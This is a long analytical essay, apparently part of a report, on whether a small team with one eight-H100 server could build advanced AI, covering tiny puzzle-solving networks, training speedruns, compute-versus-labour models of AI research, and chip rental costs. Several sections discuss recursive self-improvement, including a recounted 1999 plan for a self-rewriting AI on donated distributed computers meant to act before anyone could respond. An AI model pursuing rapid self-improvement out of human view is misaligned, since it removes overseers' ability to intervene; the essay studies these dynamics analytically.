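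Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified an earlier design into the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters. The network keeps a draft answer and working notes. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this process up to 16 times. The model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model with far more parameters, scored 4.9% on ARC-AGI-2. The work won first place among the papers in that year's contest, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

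Later checks made these results look much less general. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, ran the Sapient model on hidden puzzles, and *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports scores of 32% and 2%. An ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five points of Sapient's design. Revising the answer repeatedly mattered more, since going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of the ability came from training on the example grids of the test puzzles themselves. When the testers removed all the other training puzzles, the score fell only from 41% to 31%. The model never saw the answers, so this wasn't cheating, but it had to train on a puzzle's examples before it could attempt the puzzle. When solving one, it receives only the new grid and an identification number, which it has learned in training to link to the puzzle's rule.

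The Tiny Recursive Model has the same weakness. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) replaced the puzzles' correct ID numbers with random ones, and accuracy fell from 40% to zero. They also found that the published method runs the network on 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle and takes a vote. With a single attempt per puzzle, it solved 29%. The network reached 94% of its final accuracy after the first round of revision, so later rounds contribute little once training is over.

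Researchers have kept improving these networks, but large models have overtaken them. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) added 5.4 points on ARC-AGI-1 and half a point on ARC-AGI-2, and one of the related designs they list solves 99.9% of a set of very hard Sudokus. *ARC-AGI and Small Models*, an unsigned online book, reports that frontier language models score 70% to 80% on ARC-AGI-2, while the tiny networks still score below 10%.

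The ten people could easily train such a network, but it would solve only grid puzzles. Similarly, a chess program whose network is much smaller than an insect's brain can beat every human. Some tasks that seem to demand general intelligence need very little compute, though we usually learn which ones only after somebody has written the program.

### A race on one server

In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, contestants train a language model with about 124 million parameters on eight H100s, the same hardware our group owns. The fastest to reach a fixed loss holds the record. METR (2026) found that 36 people had set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 86 seconds, a 31-fold speed-up. Ideas taken directly from existing papers and software contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas a factor of 3, and inventions a factor of only 1.6.

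One of those inventions was Muon, a better rule for adjusting parameters during training. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, later adopted it, so a discovery made on a single server can be useful at a much larger scale. But METR warns that many of the other tricks may not be useful at that scale. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (Gundlach, 2026) found slightly larger gains for small models than for bigger ones, and the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the tricks probably won't scale.

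Gundlach also found that nearly all the gain came from needing fewer FLOP, rather than from using the chips better. Since much of the early progress only caught up with known research, he spread the improvement over the seven years since GPT-2, which gives about 1.6-fold a year. This is far below the sixfold yearly gain in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, partly because the contest fixes both the model's size and its training text.

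Without those restrictions, costs have fallen further. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a model slightly better than the original GPT-2 in three hours on eight H100s, for about $73 (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI paid about $43,000 to train the original in 2019. Cheaper hardware accounts for roughly a tenfold reduction, by Gundlach's estimate, and better methods and training text account for most of the remaining 60-fold.

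Human contestants don't seem to be running out of improvements. METR (2026) estimated in July that each additional 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of skilled work, worth around $2,500. The effort behind each record appears to have stayed roughly stable, which surprised METR, although the evidence is only two interviews and a language model's ratings. AI agents helped only modestly. The best ones gave better value than people up to a budget of about $3,000, and worse value beyond it. On a separate track that counts training steps, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that agents beat the human record of 2,990 steps by finishing in 2,930. That 2% saving took about 10,000 runs and 14,000 chip-hours, which would occupy the ten people's server for about ten weeks. Gundlach thinks efficiency could improve by several more orders of magnitude before it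 levels off, particularly if contestants could change the design more freely.

Predicting text draws on more kinds of knowledge than solving grid puzzles, so the contest has more bearing on general ability. But its target is fixed at the level of a weak model from 2019, so the records measure only how little compute someone needs to reach that level.

### The best models for one consumer machine

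The strongest evidence about general ability comes from models that anyone can download. In August 2026 Alibaba released Qwen 3.8 27B, a 27-billion-parameter model that writes software, answers science questions and interprets images. In Alibaba's own tests, it beats Qwen 3.7-Plus, which was among the company's strongest models three months earlier (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*).

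The full Qwen3.8 27B model takes up 55 gigabytes, too much for a gaming card. *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations* (Migdał, 2026) tests versions whose parameters are rounded more coarsely. At about four bits per parameter, the model shrinks to 17 gigabytes, fits on an RTX 4090 and does as well as the full version on a test of programming tasks. At about one bit, it shrinks to 6 gigabytes but answers hard science questions no better than chance, and it does worse when it reasons for longer.

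Byrnes's claim that broad knowledge fits into tens of gigabytes therefore looks sound, as does Cannell's point about memory traffic. The model needs about 54 billion operations per token, and an RTX 4090 can do enough arithmetic for about 1,500 tokens a second. But to produce one token for one user, the card normally has to read all 17 gigabytes, which limits it to about 60 tokens a second and leaves about 96% of its arithmetic capacity unused. Willison waited 21 minutes while the model, on its default setting, produced 22,276 tokens of reasoning about how to draw a pelican on a bicycle.

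Mixture-of-experts models partly avoid this problem, because they use only some of their parameters for each token. *Fits On A Second-Hand Graphics Card* (Hermes, 2026) reported the release of Qwen4-35B-A3B on 4 December. The model has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion at a time. Byrnes had argued that most human memories are also inactive during any one thought, which is why people sometimes need reminding. So programmers have already found one kind of sparse computation that ordinary chips handle well, although it is much coarser than the brain's.

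A gaming card still can't hold the largest open models. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8*, a guide from a company that compresses models, lists a 2.4-trillion-parameter model from the same family whose smallest version takes up 397 gigabytes. The ten people's server could hold that version, but not the 657-gigabyte one, which uses about two bits per parameter. Migdał tested extreme compression only on the small model, so it's unclear whether the large one would still work well when compressed that far.

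Unlike the puzzle solvers, these models are general, but one consumer machine can run them only because somebody else trained them on far more hardware. If Alibaba used 30 trillion tokens, which is a guess, training the 27-billion-parameter model took about 5×10^24 FLOP. That equals five human lifetimes of computation at 10^15 FLOP per second, and our group's server would need more than 30 years to repeat the training.

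## Does finding better algorithms itself take a great deal of compute?

An algorithm can take little compute to run and still take a great deal to find. Suppose the ten people could run a human-level AI on their server but would need a data centre to discover how. Their shortage of insight would then be caused by a shortage of compute. If good ideas come mainly from thinking, which needs no chips, they are in a much better position.

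### What evolution's search cost

The evolutionary search that produced the human brain took an enormous amount of computation. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems that have ever lived, from the first animals with neurons to the first humans, performed the equivalent of about 10^41 FLOP. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second for the brain, 30 years of one human life take 10^24 FLOP. The search therefore used 10^17 times as much computation as one human brain uses while growing up and learning a profession. OpenAI's end-2025 fleet would need about three trillion years to repeat the search.

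Evolution changes genomes at random, tests each change by letting an animal live its life, and wasn't aimed at intelligence. Researchers can stop a bad experiment after an hour, work out why it failed, and look at brains for hints, so 10^41 FLOP is probably far more than they need. But it isn't a safe upper limit, because evolution may have been extraordinarily lucky on Earth. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that only planets where evolution produced intelligent beings have anyone on them to ask the question, so we would see the same history whether or not evolution was lucky here.

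The example does show that we can infer almost nothing about the compute needed to find an algorithm from the compute needed to run it. To estimate the compute needed to find one, we need evidence about how research works.

### A production function for research

Economists describe how inputs combine into output with a production function. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply one to AI research. They write the speed at which a company's algorithms improve as

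dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent φ says whether ideas get easier or harder to find. If it is below one, each doubling of A takes more research than the last. The exponent λ is at most one and allows for researchers getting in each other's way. F is research effort, which depends on K, the compute available for experiments, and L, the labour of the researchers:

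F(K, L) = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight of compute relative to labour, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company minimising its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ per cent. If σ is above one, enough of either input can make up for a lack of the other, but if it is below one, the scarce input sets a ceiling on output. As σ approaches zero, the scarcer input alone determines output, as when every lorry needs its own driver.

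If compute and labour both start at 1 and have equal weights, research effort also starts at 1. The effect of having ten times as many researchers with the same compute then depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. When σ is 2.58, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is 0.61, and 10^0.61 is about 4.1. The average of 1 and 4.1 is 2.55, and raising that to the power 1/0.61 gives 4.6, so research is 4.6 times as fast. When σ is 0.1, the exponent is −9, and 10^−9 is practically zero. The average is then 0.5, and raising that to the power −1/9 gives 1.08, so research is 8% faster.

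| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | no limit |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | about 5 |
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

The same formula gives a rough comparison between the ten people and a hypothetical frontier developer with 3,000 researchers and 800,000 research chips, which is 300 times the people and 100,000 times the hardware. If σ is 2.58, the frontier developer does research about 900 times as fast. At σ = 1 the ratio is about 5,500, and near zero it is about 100,000, because the group's people can then contribute only as much as its eight chips allow. These figures apply the formula far beyond any reasonable range and ignore λ, but they show why σ matters so much to a group with talent and hardly any hardware.

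### What four laboratories bought

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from what companies actually bought. Their data cover OpenAI from 2016, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024, which makes 27 yearly observations. They collected staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and estimates of training compute. If companies shift strongly towards compute when it gets cheaper relative to people, then compute can probably replace people. They therefore fitted the equation

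ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

where w is the wage and r the price of compute. This gave a σ of 2.58, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes.

But a test that told researchers something about GPT-2 may tell them little about a model thousands of times larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried another version, which replaces K with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its best models:

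E = x × K/T

T is the compute used to train those models. The factor x allows for learning from smaller tests, so it is 1,000 if a run a thousandth of full size is good enough. With this change, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is near zero, labour and near-frontier experiments are almost perfect complements, and adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

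The same spending data lead to opposite conclusions depending on whether compute is priced by the FLOP or by the experiment. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute while it became much cheaper relative to wages, as one would expect if it was replacing people. But training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, so a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share on experiments, as if they couldn't do without them.

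Neither estimate is very reliable. Companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio from one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments at the same level every year, and they concede that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong as a result. It also puts the same training figures on both sides of the equation, so the close fit is partly automatic. The high estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently, and the lower value would make compute and labour mild complements.

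The number of experiments the ten people can run depends heavily on how large each one must be relative to the full training run. An experiment at 1% of a 10^26 FLOP training run would occupy their server for almost seven years. At a ten-thousandth of full size it would take 24 days, so they could do about fifteen a year. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from runs that used no more than a ten-thousandth of its compute. But OpenAI was extrapolating a method it already knew to be good, and it is harder to tell from small runs which of fifteen new methods will still work in a big one.

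### Reasons to doubt a hard limit

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, considers a company that suddenly has an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers but no new chips. It starts from an argument by Epoch AI, which took its value for σ, a measure of how easily labour can replace capital such as chips, from a study of American manufacturing. At that value, 0.7, research could never go more than about six times as fast as today, however many AI researchers the company had. Estimates from elsewhere in the economy imply limits of between 2 and 100 times today's speed.

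Forethought gives several reasons to expect a higher limit in AI research. Economists usually estimate σ from cases where the ratio of workers to machines varies about twofold, and nobody has tested the formula for millionfold increases. These estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, while automated researchers might be better as well as more numerous. In a survey of eight human AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best one. Over longer periods, companies also learn to organise their work around whatever they have plenty of. Factories can take decades to do this, but fast-thinking AIs might do it in weeks.

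Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so when training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The ten people benefit as much as anyone, since they can now train a model as good as the original GPT-2 in three hours. Forethought argues that experiments near the frontier have become scarcer over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. This is its answer to the objection that only experiments near the frontier matter and that better algorithms don't make those more numerous.

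This is a good argument against the estimate near zero. If labour and near-frontier experiments were perfect complements, hiring more people could not have made up for the missing experiments. Researchers may instead have got better at learning from small runs, which would mean that x had risen. Growth in scale may also have produced much of the progress by revealing which methods work in large models. In that case, the past ten years are weaker evidence about a developer whose hardware stays the same.

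Forethought's last argument is that there are many ways to improve AI, including better training data, better tools around an existing model and cleverer small tests, so a shortage of compute would stop progress only if it blocked all of them. This variety also lets a small developer choose research that needs few chips, though that research may not lead to advanced AI.

Forethought concludes that the ceiling is probably above 30 times the present speed. It tentatively gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute by 100,000 within a year. The ceiling estimate is an informed guess, since it relies heavily on conversations with AI researchers about what they would do with unlimited help.

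Newer work has not settled the question. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, call the evidence on compute "mixed" in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They also find a gap in the argument that better algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same compute. If experiments must grow in step with frontier training runs, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for both by the same factor, and the number of useful experiments does not change. Their headline calculation, in which full automation makes progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half, leaves out any limit on compute or data. They also warn that estimates of what researchers achieve come from years when compute was growing rapidly, so some of that progress may be due to hardware.

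*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes two ways AI must improve before it can speed up its own development without new chips. It must take over a growing share of research tasks, and it must do more work per chip on the tasks it has taken over. Both happen fast enough in 49% of the simulations, and work per chip is the more likely obstacle. But the model counts only the chips that run AI researchers and deliberately leaves out those needed for experiments. The 49% therefore assumes that experiments never delay research, although such delays are the main difficulty for a group with eight chips.

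### What past discoveries took

The field's history is more encouraging for small groups. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, then at the University of Toronto, entered a contest for programs that recognise objects in photographs. Their program, AlexNet, had an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up, and much of the field switched to neural networks as a result. They trained it in under a week on two gaming graphics cards, using a number of operations that the ten people's server could do in less than two minutes.

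In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) totalled the compute used in the experiments that introduced each of 36 innovations in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3. About half needed no more hardware than eight H100s, and about half needed no more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Barnett classified seven of the 36 as coming from universities. Nine took almost no operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics or of organising the work, but several of those still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. Testing one method for spreading a model over thousands of chips took the equivalent of almost 500 H100s, though a group with one server would have no use for that method.

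The table shows how long the ten people's server would take to repeat some of these experiments at 30% of its rated 8-bit speed. The AlexNet figure covers only the final training run.

| Advance | Year | FLOP | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 5×10^17 | under 2 minutes |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4×10^19 | 2.3 hours |
| FlashAttention, which cuts memory traffic | 2022 | 6×10^20 | 36 hours |
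| DeepMind's corrected scaling laws | 2022 | 1.1×10^23 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek's compressed attention | 2024 | 1.6×10^23 | 1 year |
| Predicting several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9×10^23 | 2.6 years |

Among algorithmic innovations that took a significant amount of compute to develop, Barnett found that the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips got cheaper. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 took at least 6.6×10^22 FLOP, or five months of the server's time. If the trend continues, a typical one in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP, or almost seven years of the server's time. A company with 17,400 H100s could do that in little more than a day. So this growth is a serious obstacle for the ten people, but not for the largest companies that still count as small developers.

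Some of the increase may be unnecessary, because researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to save them. Barnett thinks they would run smaller tests and abandon bad ones earlier if chips were scarce. Research on scaling laws is a clear exception, because researchers can't discover how methods behave at large scale without scaling up at least part of the way. It took larger experiments to correct the advice that Kaplan's team had drawn from small models.

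### Why famous cases mislead

Barnett counted only the experiments reported in the paper introducing each innovation. This leaves out abandoned ideas, the earlier work the innovations built on, and later tests that confirmed the methods in large models, so the total compute used could be many times higher.

Suppose that one idea in a hundred works, and that nobody can tell which without testing. If each test takes as much compute as the experiments in the transformer paper, the server gets through all hundred in about ten days. If each takes 10^23 FLOP, as was typical in 2024, all hundred take 67 years. A group with excellent judgement might have to test only five ideas, which would take a little over three years at that scale, so good judgement is most valuable to groups that can run the fewest tests.

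Famous discoveries are also a poor guide to any one group's chances, because the field as a whole runs a large search and we remember the group that succeeded. Three people produced AlexNet with two gaming cards, but hundreds of other groups with similar equipment did not. Some small group may be likely to make a discovery even when any particular group of ten people is very unlikely to.

The timing of AlexNet also suggests that insight alone wasn't enough. Researchers had developed networks of the same general kind in the 1980s, but they needed faster chips and more than a million labelled photographs to show how good such networks could be. By 2012 two gaming cards were enough, but the same idea would have impressed few people on the hardware of a few years earlier. Somebody may already have published the next important method and seen it perform badly because the models were too small.

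### AI that chooses better experiments

If judgement saves compute, AI with good judgement could help a small developer a great deal. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose experiments. The model being tested decides what to try and interprets the results, while the same coding agent writes and runs the programs in every attempt. Each attempt gets 40 hours of chip time on one H100. The eight tasks include selecting training text, training small language models and making models resist malicious prompts. Twenty-four human experts, from organisations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, worked under the same conditions, and models are compared with the best human attempt at each task.

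Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as that standard, so it typically needed less than half the chip time to reach an equally good result. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, was only 0.03 times as efficient as the standard. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results, regardless of how quickly they reached them, has doubled only about every 15 months.

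This kind of skill multiplies K, the compute input in the production function, so it is more valuable than additional labour when compute is scarce. Even with σ near zero, making the ten people's experiments 2.3 times as efficient would speed up their progress 2.3 times, as a server 2.3 times as fast would.

The group could also afford it. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including about $100 for the chip, while an attempt by a human expert cost $9,123. Keeping all eight of the group's chips busy for a year would take about 1,750 attempts. For that many attempts, the model would cost roughly $320,000, about as much as the server, while human experts would cost $16 million.

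These tasks suit a small developer unusually well, since each needs only one chip and gives quick, clear feedback. Real research often lacks a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from two models on four of the tasks, the models' efficiency fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance. Claude Fable 5.1 also rarely repeated an experiment to check whether its result was luck, whereas the best human experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs and later ignored any improvement smaller than that.

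Another model examined 540 of the models' final submissions and about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs, and found no component that was new to the literature. Most good submissions combined known methods. But none of the human submissions contained an invention either, and 40 hours on one chip is a short time to come up with one. We therefore can't tell from this test whether AI could find the sort of algorithm Byrnes has in mind.

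*TasteVal* also gives every contestant a problem to work on, while a research group has to choose its own. Anthropic tested part of the skill of choosing problems with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Human researchers agree with the experts' preferences an estimated 77% of the time, and the best model agreed 60% of the time. Safety proposals may be harder to judge than ideas for faster training, but for now the ten people should probably pick the problem themselves and let the model plan the experiments.

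### Acceleration at Anthropic

A frontier developer can use the same models, and often better ones that it hasn't released. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

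The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the tests are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. If that is right, the redactions are a sign that frontier developers keep useful knowledge to themselves.

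METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. But Tadepalli has argued separately that growth in research compute, which is different from training compute, explains much of it. Either way, the acceleration took place at a company with the equivalent of more than a million H100s. It shows that AI can speed up research where chips for experiments are plentiful, but it is little evidence of how much AI would help where they aren't. If AI makes everyone's research twice as fast, the ten people make discoveries sooner but don't narrow Anthropic's lead.

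### AI researchers need chips too

Whitfill and Wu write the labour available for research after automation as

L = H + A × I/c

H is human labour, I is the compute available for inference, and c is the compute needed to run one AI researcher. Labour now depends on compute as well, and better algorithms (a higher A) let the same chips run more AI researchers.

Chan and colleagues estimate that such a workforce could equal 20 million human researchers, give or take a factor of ten. They divide the number of tokens OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate in a day, about 10^13, by the number AI models use on a task that takes a human researcher a day, about 500,000. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as a human expert would need no more compute to run than present models.

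If about half of OpenAI's end-2025 fleet can run 20 million AI researchers, the ten people's eight chips can run about 180, but that would leave no chips for experiments. If they split the chips evenly, about 90 AI researchers would have to share four chips for experiments. More thinking can replace some experiments. In *TasteVal*, an older Claude model seemed to use its chip time 1.38 times as well when it had to think for longer between experiments. This cost about 50% more, and the difference could be chance. But when a group runs its own AI researchers, the extra thinking uses the same chips the group was trying to save.

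If OpenAI divided its fleet in the same way, it would have over 200,000 times as many chips and AI researchers, with the same number of chips per researcher. The elasticity of substitution would then no longer affect the comparison, because both sides would have the same ratio of labour to compute. Research at OpenAI would go over 200,000 times as fast if λ is one, or about 470 times as fast if AI researchers duplicate so much work that λ is only 0.5. Today the ten people also have their own thinking, which needs no chips, but it matters less as AI takes over more of the research.

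They could rent AI models to do the research and keep all eight chips for experiments. That would be much better, provided that a frontier developer lets them use its models to build a competitor. They wouldn't need permission to use an open-weight model, but they would still have to find the chips to run it.

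## One powerful machine, bought or rented

Like our ten people, an earlier small group planned a self-improving AI without owning the hardware for it. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) described how a new non-profit, the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), might build one by 2010. He thought two programmers could start with about $100,000, and that $300,000 would fund the project for three years.

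The plan considered what the group should do once its AI showed real promise but had outgrown the computers at hand. The institute might already have adequate hardware in its basement, or the group might be able to rent it for a few days for "a couple of million bucks". If no adequate machine existed yet, the group would try the best one available, go back to research, and try again when a much better one appeared.

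In 1999 Yudkowsky had wanted to use everybody's computers. That August Brian Atkins, who later co-founded the institute with him, suggested on a mailing list that people might pay market prices for time on a network of volunteers' machines. Yudkowsky warned that such a market could make a self-improving AI too expensive to run, unless there was a tradition of donating computer time to charity projects. Later that month he wrote that a planetary computing network, some open-source AI code and an internet-connected nanotechnology laboratory would be enough to transform the world before anyone had time to panic.

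Yudkowsky's *The next 100 months* (October 1999) gave a timetable. Computer owners all over the world would donate their machines' spare time on the eighth of every month, and on 8 January 2008 the institute would use it to run its AI. The AI would start rewriting itself wholesale at 9 a.m. US Eastern time, and the whole thing would be over by 2 p.m.

The 2000 plan dropped this idea because a program running all over the internet would need a lot of publicity, would be a tempting target for regulation or protest, and could go wrong in too many ways. Yudkowsky still wanted to encourage the spread of encryption in case the project needed distributed computing. He gave little weight to the internet's slowness, which is now the main technical objection to the 1999 scheme.

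### What concentration buys

The fast links inside a server save money as well as time, because a rented chip costs the same whether it is calculating or waiting for data. If slow links cut a chip's useful speed from 30% to 3% of its rated speed, a training run takes ten times as many chip-hours.

Keeping the chips in one place also makes failures easier to handle. When many chips train one model in step, a single broken chip can stop all of them. Meta reported in 2024 that training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 1,000 would stop about every two days, and our group's server about every nine months. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, because one operator controlled all the machines and could quickly replace a part, then restart from the last saved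 copy. But a power cut in the building stops everything.

Finally, self-improvement involves steps that have to happen in order, since an AI can't build on an improvement before it has finished making it. Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of such steps:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

where s is the share of the work that must happen in sequence and N is the number of processors. Yudkowsky's plan included a new programming language, and he hoped that programs in it would run at least ten times faster on a hundred processors, if not a hundred times. By Amdahl's law, s is then one eleventh.

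Suppose one round of self-improvement takes eleven hours on one processor, and one of those hours can't be divided among several processors. A hundred processors reduce the other ten hours to six minutes, so the round takes 1.1 hours. With a million processors, it would still take an hour. Suppose also that the AI ends each round by sending out a new version of itself, the size of the 55-gigabyte Qwen model. Over a 60-megabit home connection, the transfer takes two hours, so the round with a hundred processors takes 3.1 hours instead of 1.1. Inside a server, the transfer takes less than a second.

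Faster processors can shorten the hour of work that can't be divided, but adding more processors can't. Amdahl's law matters less when the AI has a thousand unrelated ideas to test, since it can test them all at once. It matters most in the sort of intelligence explosion Yudkowsky imagined, where each version of the AI designs the next.

### What a chip costs by the hour

The market in computing time that Yudkowsky worried about now exists. In mid-October 2026, an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in an index of actual deals with specialist rental firms, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). The largest cloud companies charge much more. In September, a server with eight H100s cost $55.04 an hour at Amazon and $88.49 at Google, or $6.88 and $11.06 per chip (Laurent, *Cloud GPU Rental Prices*, 2026). IntuitionLabs,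 the consultancy that published Laurent's comparison, found prices between $1.99 and $6.79 at specialist firms and marketplaces.

A low price doesn't help a developer who can't find a machine. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists H100s without a long contract as sold out from February to April 2026, and its *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) also describes chips as very hard to find at that time. Contract prices rose from $1.45–$1.95 in October 2025 to $2.10–$2.70 in April 2026, even though the H100 was by then an old chip.

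By late November there was a sudden surplus, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. A small developer who rents by the hour benefits from a surplus but may find nothing to rent in a shortage.

Newer chips can be cheaper for the same work. SemiAnalysis put the B200 at $3.68 an hour in April 2026. If one B200 does the work of two and a half H100s, as Epoch AI assumes, that comes to $1.47 an hour for each H100 it replaces. The saving may have shrunk since then. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) found that the median advertised price of the newest chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. However, that group includes a gaming chip as well as the B200, and the providers in the sample change from month to month.

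### The price of a training run

Renting a thousand chips for ten days costs about as much as renting ten chips for a thousand days, so a developer who rents can finish a run sooner without spending much more. Our group's own server can't feasibly complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, but anyone with about $130 million could rent enough chips to finish it in months.

The table uses the $2.74 price and assumes that an H100 achieves 30% of its rated 8-bit speed. One chip-hour then provides

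0.3 × 1,979×10^12 × 3,600 ≈ 2.14×10^18 FLOP

The fourth column adds a hundred experiments, each 1% the size of the final run, and one full-size run that fails halfway. Together with the final run, these take 2.5 times the compute of the final run alone.

| Final run | Chip-hours | Rent for the final run | Rent with experiments and a failed run | Time for the final run on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
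| 10^22 FLOP | 4,700 | $13,000 | $32,000 | 5 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | 468,000 | $1.3 million | $3.2 million | 20 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 4.7 million | $13 million | $32 million | 195 days |

These prices are near the low end. Training with 16-bit numbers doubles them, and using Amazon's rates multiplies them by another two and a half. Real runs can also be less efficient than assumed here. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, which would be 1.5 million chip-hours on these assumptions, but the company reported 2.8 million. The allowance for experiments is a guess. A developer who follows a published recipe may need fewer experiments, and one with an untested idea may need far more.

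An individual could pay for a run of 10^22 FLOP. Byrnes guesses that training a human-level AI would take about twice that, which would cost $26,000. If he is right, almost any group that knew the method could afford to use it. At 10^24 FLOP, or 30 years of brain activity by Carlsmith's estimate, the ten people would need investors. Even including experiments, though, renting the hardware would cost less than employing the team for two years at $200,000 per person per year. Yudkowsky's "couple of million" would be enough for the final run. That would cover renting a thousand H100s for a month, or ten thousand for three days if that many were available.

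The ten people probably couldn't raise $32 million for a 10^25 run unless they already had something impressive to show. Safe Superintelligence's $3 billion would have paid for more than ninety such projects. A 10^26 run would cost about $320 million, including experiments and a failed run, so only the richest small developers could attempt one.

With present methods, however, even the runs our group can afford are mostly not worth the money. Anyone can download Qwen 3.8 27B for free, though training it probably took more compute than a 10^24 run. Distilling a stronger model into one with 32 billion parameters costs only about $1,000 in machine rental. A small developer therefore has little reason to pretrain its own model unless it has a new method to try.

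If the method produces an AI that can do research, the group also has to pay to run it. Renting a thousand H100s costs $24 million a year. Chan and colleagues' estimate implies that this many chips could run about 23,000 AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten. That is cheap for so much labour, but it is almost eight times the cost of the whole 10^24 project, and the group would have to pay it every year.

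### Buying or renting

At the earlier figure of $40,000 per installed H100, the ten people's server costs $320,000. It draws about 10 kilowatts, and cooling might add another three. If electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the bill comes to about $17,000 a year. Renting eight H100s around the clock at $2.74 costs $192,000 a year, so buying pays off after

320,000 / (192,000 − 17,000) ≈ 1.8 years

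or 22 months. At Amazon's price it would take only about eight months. If the group uses the chips only half the time and can return rented ones whenever it has no work for them, buying takes more than three and a half years to pay off.

| Eight H100s | Cost over two years | Cost over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Rented at $2.74, always in use | $384,000 | $576,000 |
| Rented at $2.74, half the time | $192,000 | $288,000 |
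| Rented from Amazon, always in use | $964,000 | $1.4 million |
| Bought, worthless at the end | $354,000 | $371,000 |
| Bought, then sold for half the price | $194,000 | $211,000 |

The two purchase rows assume constant use and leave out repairs, insurance and the time spent looking after the machine. IntuitionLabs gives a figure of $2.60 to $2.90 for each hour a chip is in use, at 80% to 90% utilisation. If that is the full cost of ownership, buying saves almost nothing over renting at $2.74.

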